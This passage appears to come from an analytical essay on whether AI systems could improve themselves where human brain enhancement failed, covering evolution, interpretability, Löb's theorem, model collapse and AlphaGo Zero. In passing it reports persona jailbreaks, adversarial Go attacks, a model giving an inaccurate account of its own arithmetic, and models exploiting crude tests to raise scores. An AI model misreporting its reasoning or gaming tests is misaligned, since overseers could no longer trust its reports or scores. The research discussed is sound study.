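These animals show that a designer can improve an existing brain in some respects by changing a single gene. But people chose the genes, and neither the mice nor the monkeys could use their better memories to choose another gene to change, so the experiments don't show that an improved brain can make further improvements to itself.

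### Whether children improve themselves

All these methods act on people from outside. *AI self-improvement is possible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that every child improves its own intelligence from within, by using simple mental systems to build more capable ones. If so, billions of people have succeeded at improving their own intelligence, contrary to the argument from human failure.

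The essay reaches this conclusion mainly by elimination:

1. Humans take longer to grow up than any other animal, and human children are slow to learn even basic skills such as walking. This is costly, so it must have some benefit.
2. Bodily growth can't be the reason, because horses are larger and grow up faster.
3. Human reactions are about as fast as those of animals of similar size, so our basic skills probably don't pass through many more layers of processing.
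4. Humans might simply be born with a better design for learning. But children who become exceptionally clever adults tend to be ahead early on, so a better design should also put human infants ahead of other animals. They are behind.
5. The remaining possibility is that human children spend the time building new mental systems out of earlier ones, where other animals rely on direct trial and error.

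The essay supports the last step with everyday examples. Someone learning a new game may first play it like a familiar one and then adjust, which suggests that people can deliberately reuse one skill to build another. Simple urges can also override complex plans, as when a dieter eats a cake put in front of them. The urge seems to depend on what the dieter knows, since people don't try to eat fruit they know is plastic. The essay infers that older, simpler systems supervise cleverer ones that they helped to produce.

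This argument works by elimination, so it depends on a complete list of alternatives. One commenter offers another explanation for the slow start. A baby born with a more developed brain would need about three more months in the womb, and its head would make birth very dangerous for the mother. That could explain why newborns are helpless, but it less easily explains why childhood continues for many years after the brain has nearly reached its full size. Long childhoods might also give people time to learn a large culture from others. The comparison in step 4 is shaky too, because clever and average children may not differ in the same way that children and foals do.

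If the essay is right, child development is a case of a mind making itself more capable, but a limited one. Evolution supplied the starting systems and the schedule on which they develop. The improvement levels off in adulthood, the next child starts again from roughly the same place, and the process has never taken anyone beyond the human range.

### Which form of the premise survives

Humans have raised their own intelligence, unless we exclude iodine because it only repairs a deficit and schooling because it teaches skills. Anyone who excludes these must also ignore the memory gains in older people or count them as repairs. By the same standard, fixing a fault in a model or training it on better data would not count as raising an AI's intelligence.

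The more careful claim that nobody has made healthy, well-fed, educated people much more intelligent is true. No method has taken people beyond the existing human range, and the most reliable one adds a few points a year for a limited time. But many of the methods that might do more involve altering human embryos, which most countries restrict and most scientists consider unsafe. The lack of success is therefore partly due to what people have been unwilling to try, and is a poor estimate of what they could do.

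It also remains true that no change to the human brain has clearly made the next change easier to find, which is the version of the claim that matters most for recursive self-improvement. But the gains have been so small that we would hardly notice if one had. If a drug made every brain researcher 2 per cent more productive, a discovery that would otherwise have taken 20 years would take 19.6. Nobody could distinguish that difference of about five months from the ordinary variation in the pace of research. Humans have never made a gain large enough to test whether greater intelligence would lead to further gains.

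## Why brains are hard to improve and whether software is different

People have tried for over a century to raise human intelligence, and most of their methods have added a few IQ points at best. One possible reason is that brains have to grow inside a skull, a limit that software doesn't have. Another is that nobody understands how intelligence works, which could also make it hard for an AI system to improve itself.

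### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg pose a question to anyone who proposes to enhance the human body or mind: if the change would be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge.

Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years. If a small genetic change could make an animal much cleverer without any drawback, some animal would probably have been born with it by now and left more offspring. A drug that seems to raise intelligence without a drawback therefore probably has one that nobody has noticed. Bostrom and Sandberg compare evolution to an engineer far better than any human, ask how a worse engineer could improve the work, and give three kinds of answer.

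**Trade-offs have changed.** The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, and about 60 per cent in newborns. Our ancestors often went hungry, so a larger or busier brain could easily have required more food than it helped them find. A larger head also made birth more dangerous. Most people in rich countries now have plenty to eat, and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section. A drug that gave people more mental energy but made them burn more calories could therefore be an improvement today, and past food shortages explain why we didn't evolve that way. Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious about drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and its other functions are still poorly understood.

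**People want different things from what evolution favours.** Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. Contraception gives people more control over their lives, but a gene that let its carriers switch off their fertility at will would probably soon disappear. So people could invent the contraceptive pill without being better engineers than evolution. The same could be true of a gift for mathematics, if it makes life better without leading to more children. But Bostrom and Sandberg warn that anyone who explains a missing enhancement this way should be able to say how it would reduce the number of offspring. If they can't, the enhancement probably has some effect they have missed. For example, the mice whose extra NR2B improved their memory also reacted more strongly to lasting pain.

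**Evolution could not make some useful changes.** The appendix easily becomes infected, and our ancestors might have been better off without one. But people with a smaller appendix seem to get appendicitis more often, so natural selection could not shrink it away gradually. A surgeon can remove it in one operation. Living things also cannot make some materials, so no animal could have evolved high-performance silicon chips to help its neurons, however useful they would have been.

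Evolution can also simply be too slow. Suppose that a new version of a gene raises fitness by a proportion s. The number of generations it needs to go from a share p₀ of the population's genes to a share p₁ is roughly

t = (1/s) × ln[p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁))]

A gene that gives its carriers an advantage of 0.1 per cent, even in a single copy, takes about 9,200 generations to spread from a frequency of 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. Bostrom and Sandberg mistakenly give this figure for a recessive gene, which works only in people who have two copies. Hardly anyone has two copies of a rare gene, so a recessive one would need about ten million generations, which strengthens their point about slowness.

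Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, give the digestion of milk as an example. The ability to digest milk sugar in adulthood has been spreading for 5,000 to 10,000 years, but only about 35 per cent of adults have it. The rest can take a pill that helps them digest it. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that formal mathematics may be a similar case, because our ancestors had so little use for it. A minor change to the brain might make us much better at mathematics, though it would perhaps weaken our sense of smell.

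### Algernon's law

As a teenager, Yudkowsky (1996) had reached a similar conclusion, which he stated as a rule in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He named the rule after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose artificially raised intelligence does not last.

He reasoned that human brains had grown quickly and recently, so their parts should not yet depend on one another so tightly that they can't change further. If a simple mutation could make people far more intelligent, it should already have appeared and spread. It hasn't spread, so it must do harm in some other way.

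The wording leaves several exceptions. An enhancement doesn't have to be simple, and Yudkowsky points out that designers could combine changes that would each be harmful alone but compensate for one another. Evolution would take ages to assemble such a combination. An enhancement can also make a person smarter without benefiting their genes. In a 1997 mailing-list exchange, *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, Michael Bowling objected that the rule doesn't limit how intelligent a person could become and implies only that their genes would be at risk.

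Yudkowsky always allowed exceptions to the law. He compared it to Murphy's law rather than to the speed of light, and wrote that people could get around it, but not "by accident". One way would be to shift mental resources from some abilities to others, producing a specialist with blind spots. By 2002 he claimed only that a simple enhancement is "probably" a disadvantage.

*What is Algernon's Law?* adds iodised salt as an exception, since evolution had no way to put iodine in people's food. The example is fair, but iodine mostly repairs a deficiency. The essayist Gwern (2013), in *Algernon's Law*, avoids this complication by claiming that a healthy young person with an IQ in the 130s can do nothing to raise their underlying intelligence by 20 points. The record of drugs, brain training and electrical stimulation since then gives no reason to disagree. But his claim covers only existing methods,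 not what people could do if they understood the brain much better.

### Whether models have an equivalent

Algernon's law depends on natural selection, which did not produce AI systems. But we can still ask why a model's developers haven't already made a proposed improvement. Hanson's argument about investment rests on much the same question. It is harder to answer the more thoroughly people have already searched for improvements. The transformer dates only from 2017, so there is much less reason to think that engineers have found all the easy improvements to it than that evolution has found all those to brains.

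The evolutionary challenge has a close equivalent inside a trained network. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units, in a great many small steps that together reduce the network's errors. Once this process has levelled off, most small changes to the weights make the network worse, just as most mutations that have any effect harm an animal. If a model tried to improve itself by altering a few of its weights, there would have to be some reason why training had not already made the change. But developers can also change the design and train a new network from scratch, whereas evolution can't start again with brains because every generation has to survive with the brain it has.

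Differences in goals matter for models too. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text, but its developers want it to give helpful answers. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI further trained versions of the company's GPT-3 model using answers that people had written and ranked. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Relatively little extra training improved the answers this much because the first round had trained the model to predict text, not to be helpful.

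### Editing, copying and testing

An adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons and something like 100 trillion connections. In 2024 Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a detailed map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which surgeons had removed from an epilepsy patient. The sample was roughly a millionth of a brain and contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. The researchers had to cut it into more than 5,000 slices to see them. Nobody can map a living person's whole brain in this detail, let alone change its connections one by one. Engineers can read every weight in an AI model exactly and change any of them with a short command.

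They can also copy the model and alter only the copy. If the alteration makes it worse, they can delete the copy and go back to the original. A person can't be copied this way, and even an identical twin shares only their genes, not what they have learned.

Copies also make improvements easier to detect. Suppose a drug raises IQ by 2 points. People's scores vary so much that a simple trial would need about 880 people on the drug and 880 on a placebo to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 per cent significance level (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 2² ≈ 882). Two copies of a model start with the same abilities, so engineers can alter one, give both the same questions and compare the answers, though they still need enough questions to rule out luck.

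This advantage is smaller for changes to the training process, because the only full test is to train a new model. Companies can't afford to do that hundreds of times with their largest models. They try ideas on small models instead, and some ideas that help a small model barely help a large one.

Experiments on people also face restrictions that rightly don't apply to most software. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, requires researchers to obtain voluntary consent and avoid unnecessary suffering. Nobody may damage a child's brain to find out what each part does, but engineers routinely do this to copies of a neural network. Governments could also restrict experiments on AI because of the danger to other people. Both kinds of restriction depend on what people decide to allow, so we can learn little from them about what a designer could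 achieve.

Animal breeding gives some idea of what happens when researchers have more freedom and shorter generations. The psychologist Robert Tryon bred rats that learned a maze quickly with each other, and slow learners with each other. After about seven generations, the two groups' scores barely overlapped. But when L. V. Searle compared their descendants on other tasks in 1949, the fast learners' descendants were not better at everything. The two groups seemed to differ partly in motivation and fearfulness. Tryon had bred rats that did much better on his own test, but there was little evidence that they were more intelligent. AI developers who select models by their scores could likewise get higher scores without much gain in intelligence.

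### Four generations and 400 cycles

If parents are about 25 on average when they have children, a century contains four human generations. A company that finished a new model every three months would produce 400 in that time. Each human generation also needs years of education before it can help with the next, while a new model can start work as soon as its developers have tested it.

Having 100 times as many cycles need not produce 100 times as much improvement, because the total also depends on how much each cycle adds. If each of the 400 cycles made a system 1 per cent better on some scale, the final system would be about 53 times as good as the first (1.01⁴⁰⁰). If the first cycle added 1 per cent and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would be about 2 per cent. Four human generations that each gained 20 per cent would exceed that by far, roughly doubling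 the starting level (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

Fast cycles achieve very little if the designer is as blind as evolution. The gene with a 0.1 per cent advantage needed 9,200 generations to spread through half the population. At three months per generation, that would still take 2,300 years, and after the first century (400 generations) the gene's share would have risen only from 0.01 to about 0.015 per cent. A real example is the *E. coli* that Richard Lenski began breeding in 1988. After more than 75,000 generations they are still bacteria, though they have become much better at growing in the laboratory's flasks, which is what the experiment selects for.

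So more cycles help only if developers have a good way of choosing what to change. The figure of 400 is also a high estimate, because some new models are minor updates and a factory that makes better chips takes years to build. Even so, three months is so much shorter than 25 years that AI developers could waste most of their cycles and still get many more useful attempts than people who tried to improve human brains by breeding.

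### Yudkowsky's argument from access to code

Yudkowsky thinks an AI system that could rewrite its own code would be in a fundamentally different position from a human. In his 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he describes human progress as a series of layers. Evolution built the brain, the brain acquires knowledge, and some of that knowledge, such as the scientific method, helps people acquire more. People have greatly improved the upper layers, but nothing they have learned has allowed them to redesign the brain itself.

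An AI system that could rewrite its own code could use what it discovered about intelligence to improve the program that makes the discoveries, and the improved program could then look for more. Humans lack this ability, which would explain why civilisation can improve so much while human brains stay much the same.

But access to code is not enough for self-improvement. Scientists announced an essentially complete human genome sequence in 2003, anyone can download its three billion letters, and laboratories can edit genes. Yet nobody knows which letters to change to produce a much more intelligent person. Yampolskiy's compiler had full access to its own code, but it stopped improving after a few passes.

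Most of what a language model can do is also learned in training rather than written in its code. nanoGPT, a public program by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, can reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 model. Its two main files, one describing the network and the other training it, have about 300 lines each. The finished model has 124 million weights, which contain nearly everything it has learned. An AI system could read all 600 lines of code in seconds and still not know why the model gives a particular answer.

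A supporter of Yudkowsky can reply that the 600 lines are what matter for making a successor. An AI system could improve the training code or choose better data, then train a new network without knowing what any single weight does. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. The reply is convincing because AI companies already make more capable models whose weights they do not understand. But it changes the claim from an AI rewriting itself to an AI designing a successor, which requires the expense and delay of a new training run.

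More complex systems are not necessarily harder to improve, as Yudkowsky argued in a 2002 mailing-list message, *Re: improvement via evolution*. In a complex animal, he argued, a mutation in one gene can change many parts in a coordinated way, so complexity gives evolution more ways to alter the animal. AI developers can also change many parts at once. They can make a network larger or change the mix of training texts, and training will adjust billions of weights to suit.

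### What researchers can read and change in trained networks

Researchers can watch every step of a network's calculations, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but they still find most of those steps very hard to interpret. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. Before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, it had already activated the word "rabbit" as a possible rhyme. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model ended the line with a different rhyme.

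The researchers also looked at how the model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the answer while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. So a model's account of its own workings can be wrong, even for simple arithmetic. The tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only part of what the network did.

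In a later Anthropic study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Lindsey tested directly whether models can notice their own internal states. He inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. That is better than most people would have expected, but far too unreliable for a system to rely on when rebuilding itself.

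Changing the facts stored in a neural network has also turned out to be harder than it first appeared. Some methods alter selected weights to replace one fact with another, such as the name of a country's leader. Wanli Yang and colleagues (2025) tested these methods under more realistic conditions in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. The edits succeeded about 38 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier reports, partly because the earlier tests had fed the model parts of the correct answer as it replied. The methods failed badly when the researchers made many edits to the same model one after another.

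Broad changes to behaviour can work better. In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of activity in three open models that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant. Some users try to get harmful answers by persuading a model to play a different character. The researchers roughly halved these answers by keeping the activity within its normal range, with little or no loss on tests of ability. But like the other edits described here, this one changed how a model used its existing abilities and did not make it better at reasoning in general.

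Engineers could instead build networks that are easier to understand. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They could then isolate the few units that did a simple job, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to close a quotation in computer code. But for a given size, models with fewer connections were less capable. The researchers also had trouble keeping the networks understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny number by current standards.

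For now, AI systems have excellent access to their weights but understand them poorly, which seriously limits how far a system could improve itself by editing them directly. This lack of understanding is a much smaller obstacle to designing a successor, although developers who don't understand a new model will find it harder to make sure it is safe to use.

### Waiting for results

A person or AI system that designs a successor has to find out whether it is better. A program can check in seconds whether code gives the right output, but testing whether a model can run a research project well takes much longer, because the model has to run one. A year-long project doesn't fit into a three-month cycle. Faster thinking doesn't remove these delays, for the same reason that it doesn't remove Chollet's bottlenecks.

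To save time, developers use shorter tests that they hope will predict success on longer ones, but they may end up selecting for success on the short tests alone, as Tryon did with his rats. An accurate simulation would help in some fields, though someone would first have to check it against the real world.

Slow feedback is a general barrier because it affects every designer, biological or artificial. It slows improvement but does not by itself prevent it. It should matter less for AI research than for human enhancement, where the final test of a change to an embryo takes about 20 years.

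The last column of the table gives the confidence that each cause is classified correctly, not how large the obstacle is.

| Cause of human failure | Does it hold for AI? | Kind of barrier | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution has probably found most simple, cost-free improvements to brains | Only weakly. Training leaves few easy changes to a model's weights, but developers can change the design and start again | Mainly lineage-specific | Fairly high |
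| Nobody can read or set the connections of a living brain | No. Engineers can read and change every weight | Lineage-specific | Very high |
| A person has no copies or backups | No, though full tests of new training methods are expensive | Lineage-specific | Very high |
| A human generation takes about 25 years | No. Development cycles can take months, but many may bring no gain | Lineage-specific | Very high |
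| Ethics and law restrict experiments on people | Mostly not at present, though governments could restrict AI experiments too | Neither. It is a human choice | High |
| Nobody understands in detail how brains produce intelligence | Largely yes. This limits direct editing more than the design of successors | Possibly general | Low |
| Results from the real world can take years | Yes, but much less for software than for children | General, as a limit on speed | High that some delay remains, low on how much |
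| People may share mistaken ideas about intelligence | Possibly, because models learn from human writing | Lineage-specific in origin, but it may carry over | Very low |

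## Whether any principle stops a designer from making something more capable

Slow feedback only delays a designer. A stronger general barrier would be a result in logic or mathematics that no designer could get around, like the one Turing proved in 1936. People have proposed several such results, most of them true, but they don't show that self-improvement is impossible.

Notation from *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) makes the claim precise. Let G(x) be system x's level of some ability, and G′(x) the highest level of that ability in any system x could create. The proposed principle is that G′(x) never exceeds G(x), so a single designer with G′(x) > G(x) would refute it.

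### Products and makers

Living things descend from much simpler ones, so something must be wrong with the argument that a product cannot exceed its maker. Many people feel that it cannot, and John von Neumann gave a good reason for thinking so in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. More generally, an automaton that builds another seems to need a complete description of it plus instructions for doing the work. By this reasoning, the maker should be more complicated than its product, and complexity should fall with every generation.

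Von Neumann resolved the conflict by designing an automaton on paper. It floats among spare parts and carries a tape that describes a machine. It has three units:

1. A copier, B, turns the tape into two identical tapes.
2. A constructor, A, follows one tape, using it up, and builds the machine that the tape describes.
3. A controller, C, runs the other two in order, attaches the remaining tape to the new machine and releases it.

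If the tape describes A + B + C, the automaton reproduces itself. If the tape describes A + B + C + D, where D is any extra device, the result is

(A + B + C) + tape(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + tape(A + B + C + D)

The new machine has everything its maker had, plus D. Later generations also inherit any random change to the part of the tape that describes D, much like a mutation.

Von Neumann concluded that automata below a certain threshold of complexity can build only automata simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complicated ones, which can do the same. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, though he admitted that nobody knew how to measure complexity properly.

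His construction refutes the principle for complexity but not for ability. Someone or something has to write the description of D, and a bad description produces a machine that is more complicated but worse. So making a better machine might still require a better designer, even though it doesn't require a better builder.

A modern version of the intuition uses information instead of parts. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a program takes no input and writes a second program, the second can have only slightly greater Kolmogorov complexity than the first, because running the first is one way to produce the second. This theorem applies to AI systems too, but it doesn't limit the skill a system can gain through computation. For example, a short program can play millions of games against itself and end up with an excellent player.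 That player still has low Kolmogorov complexity, since anyone could produce it again by rerunning the short program with the same random numbers.

### Whether a mind can understand itself

Another argument starts from the claim that a designer must fully understand a mind to improve it. No mind could fully understand itself, the argument goes, because it would need room for a complete model of itself as well as for everything else.

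Von Neumann's automaton carries a complete description of its own machinery on a tape. The automaton copies the tape, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself, and this avoids an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result, the recursion theorem, which implies that a program can use its own complete code. People can also write a model down or divide it among thousands of specialists. And wheat breeders and AI companies have shown that designers can improve something without fully understanding it.

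A weaker claim is more plausible. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models make only shallow changes to themselves because they can't reliably predict how useful a deeper change would be. It cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models revised their own text. The gains usually ran out within a few rounds, and the models often failed to correct a mistake even when shown where it was. Those models were much weaker than the ones available in late 2026. A designer that can build and test a successor also has less need to predict how well it will work.

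### Gödel's theorems

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, cannot prove some true statements about numbers, nor its own consistency. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human minds must therefore be more than machines, roughly because a person can see that a certain statement is true although the machine cannot prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a similar argument.

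The usual objection is that a person can see that the statement is true only by assuming the system is consistent. The system can itself prove that if it is consistent, the statement is true. For a system as complicated as a mind, the person is in no better position to know whether the assumption is true.

Chalmers adds that machines could be as intelligent as people even if Penrose were right. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can imitate, but he accepts that these processes are physical. Engineers could presumably build a machine that uses them.

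Gödel's theorems also don't imply that a successor must be weaker than its designer. Suppose that every theorem of a system T is true. Adding the axiom "T is consistent" gives a stronger system, which proves everything T proves and at least one thing more. A very short program could write this axiom, then the corresponding one for the new system, and so on. However, T cannot prove that adding the axiom is safe.

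### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined a similar difficulty in 2013. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* describes an agent that builds a slightly better version of itself, which then does the same. The first agent needs some assurance that all the later ones will keep its goals.

Suppose that the agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action serves its goal. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule. To approve this plan, the agent has to prove that whenever T proves that an action is good, the action really is good. If □P means "T proves P", it needs

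□P → P

for every statement P of the form "this action is good". But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can prove □P → P only when T already proves P. The agent would have to check each of the successor's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. It could instead approve a successor that uses a weaker system than T, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Logicians call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

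*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a self-modifying agent can't even confirm that its present reasoning is sound. So an agent that leaves its own code alone faces the same obstacle and has no proof of its reliability either. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had also found two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power.

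Others have changed the logic or dropped the demand for proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, and offers two replacements that don't. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next.

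*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether proof is the right standard. A proof about the outside world has to start from assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical estimate based on the same assumptions. That seems right, and it makes the obstacle less important in practice.

The Löbian obstacle matters for safety because people would like to be sure that a more capable successor will keep the goals they gave the first system. It doesn't stop a less cautious designer from making that successor. AI companies release new models without proof that the models will keep the goals given to earlier ones.

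### Finding improvements by trial

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic test that always finishes can accept every proposed update that is a real improvement and reject all others.

The proof gives a program a quality score of 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program scores 0 and a perfect gate exists. By Kleene's theorem, someone could write an update that runs the gate on the update's own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies. If the gate accepts the update, the update outputs 0, so the gate has accepted an update that is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the update outputs 1, so the gate has missed a real improvement. The gate is wrong in both cases, so a perfect gate cannot exist. Moser and colleagues also rule out a gate that uses random numbers and only has to be right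 two thirds of the time on each update.

They also state that self-improvement can still occur. A gate can avoid all false approvals by accepting only updates that come with a proof. The Gödel machine, a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, works this way. It is a program that rewrites its code only after proving that the change will help. Such a gate misses infinitely many genuine improvements, but it can still approve others.

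A designer who doesn't insist on proof can test changes instead. If developers set a time limit and a maximum number of proposals, a gate can run every proposal and select one that scores higher within the limit. The self-contradictory update can't defeat this gate, because it would have to run the whole gate before its own time ran out. Suppose only one change in 1,000 helps and the test can detect it. A designer who tries 1,000 random changes has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that helps (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and one who tries 5,000 has a chance of over 99 per cent.

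The test may measure the wrong thing. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that keeps raising the test score while the program gets worse. In an example with ten tasks, the first program can solve all ten, but too slowly to score within the time limit. Each update makes the program fast enough on one more task but unable to do another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

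### Training on one's own outputs

The computer scientist Hector Zenil has proposed a limit aimed directly at today's AI systems. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, considers a series of models that learn partly from one another's outputs. Let P be the distribution of real data, such as human writing, let Q_t be the distribution of outputs from model number t, and let α_t be the share of real data in the next round of training. The next model learns from the mixture

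α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

and matches it as closely as it can. Zenil assumes that a system which improves itself without human help must eventually rely almost entirely on its own outputs, so α_t falls towards zero.

If α_t is zero, variety disappears. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare bird, and the next model learns from 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Zenil assumes a model flexible enough to reproduce its sample closely. If that happens and the model reproduces only what it has seen, later models have nowhere to learn about the bird. Other rare things disappear in the same way, until the outputs are nearly all alike.

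Errors also build up. Suppose each round adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to an average. After 100 rounds without real data, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 10 (√100). If every round includes 10 per cent real data, the accumulated error is repeatedly reduced, and its standard deviation levels off at about 2.3.

Zenil himself proves that the models converge on P, the distribution of the real data, if the share of real data stays constant and above zero and each model can match any mixture perfectly. If 10 per cent of the data is real, about 12 per cent of the original discrepancy remains after 20 rounds (0.9²⁰). But a series of models that converges on human writing doesn't thereby surpass it.

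The collapse also depends on throwing old data away. If each model instead trains on the original real data plus an equally large batch of outputs from every earlier model, each new batch makes up a smaller part of the total, so its errors matter less. The variance of the error in the average is then at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.64 times that of the first model, however many rounds there are, even though the share of real data falls towards zero. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that keeping the old data also prevented collapse in small language models.

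Developers can also train only on outputs that pass a test, such as programs that run correctly. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) still counts a method as self-improvement if it uses outside verifiers or evaluators.

Zenil anticipates this reply. He accepts that AlphaZero, a later version of AlphaGo Zero, improved by playing against itself, but says the rules of the game gave it a perfect judge, which open-ended work lacks. If another model does the judging, he expects that judge to degrade too, and if the test is a crude fixed rule, the model being trained will learn to exploit it.

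He is right about exploitation, but a test doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's proposals are good, and a test passes 80 per cent of good proposals and 20 per cent of bad ones. About 31 per cent of the proposals that pass will be good. If a proposal has to pass three such tests whose errors are independent, the figure rises to about 88 per cent. The calculation fails if the tests all make the same mistakes or if the model learns to produce bad proposals that pass them.

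A revised version of Zenil's paper is more moderate. Zenil writes there that self-improvement depends on whether a proposal survives "a test whose outcome is not fixed by the model's own current beliefs". Designers can often meet this condition.

Zenil's theorems also concern only the data, while an AI system that designs a successor can keep the human data and change the network or the training method. Zenil relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about their source. The limit is therefore the information in the data, which may be much more than the current model has learned from them. A model trained on its own output is unlikely to improve much, but a successor with a better design could learn more from the original human data.

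### Natural selection and AlphaGo Zero

Natural selection is an unintelligent process that produced human intelligence without proofs, a plan or any understanding of brains. It is therefore false that intelligence can come only from an equal or greater intelligence.

Chalmers goes further and argues that if evolution produced human-level intelligence by ordinary physical means, people should be able to produce it too, and much faster because they can think ahead. He admits that evolution might have needed an enormously complex history that nobody could repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. Luck is hard to dismiss because anyone who can ask the question must live somewhere that evolution succeeded, however unlikely that was. Our existence therefore shows that intelligence can arise this way, but is little evidence of how difficult it is. As in the comparison with chimpanzees, the intelligence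 also evolved without a mind designing it.

AlphaGo Zero comes closer, because people designed it. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, who published their results in October 2017, began with a neural network that played at random. Training repeated four steps:

1. For each position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win.
2. The program used these estimates to search through possible continuations, running 1,600 simulations for each move. This usually led to a better move than the network would have chosen without searching.
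3. At the end of the game, the rules determined the winner.
4. Training adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the moves the search had preferred and to the actual result. The next search then started from better estimates.

A new version of the network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games between them, so nobody had to prove that it was better. A version that was no better would pass this test about 2 per cent of the time by luck.

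After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

AlphaGo Zero's makers are therefore a clear case of G′(x) > G(x) for skill at Go. The program learned only from its own games, but it did not collapse as in Zenil's model, because its search found better moves than the network alone and the rules determined who had won.

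Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because each attempt is quick and takes little computation. A designer of AI systems who had to train and test a large model each time could never make 4.9 million attempts. Some parts of AI development, such as making a program run faster or predicting text that a model has not seen before, are more like Go. But unlike Go players, researchers also have to decide what problem to work on.

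A program with a perfect score can still have serious weaknesses. Tony Wang and colleagues (2023) trained programs to play against KataGo, a very strong Go program that also learned mainly from its own games. Their programs won more than 97 per cent of the time by leading KataGo into serious blunders, though they did not play Go well in general. Expert human players could copy the method. Such positions had rarely come up in KataGo's own games, so playing more of the same games had not corrected the weakness.

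### Extendible methods

Chalmers argues more generally that people could build something more intelligent than themselves. His argument depends on the idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones.

1. If people create human-level AI, they will do so by an extendible method.
2. They will soon be able to extend that method.
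3. Extending it will produce AI more intelligent than any human.
4. So human-level AI will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, unless people choose not to build it or something like a war prevents them.

The second and third steps follow from the definition, so the argument depends on the first. People already create human-level intelligence reliably by having children, but better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer is not clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expects machine learning, ordinary programming and artificial evolution to be extendible, since people can usually improve a program or a learning process.

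If he is right, the argument suggests that the human failure came from the method people used. Until recently, they had only one way of making new minds, and they could not extend it.

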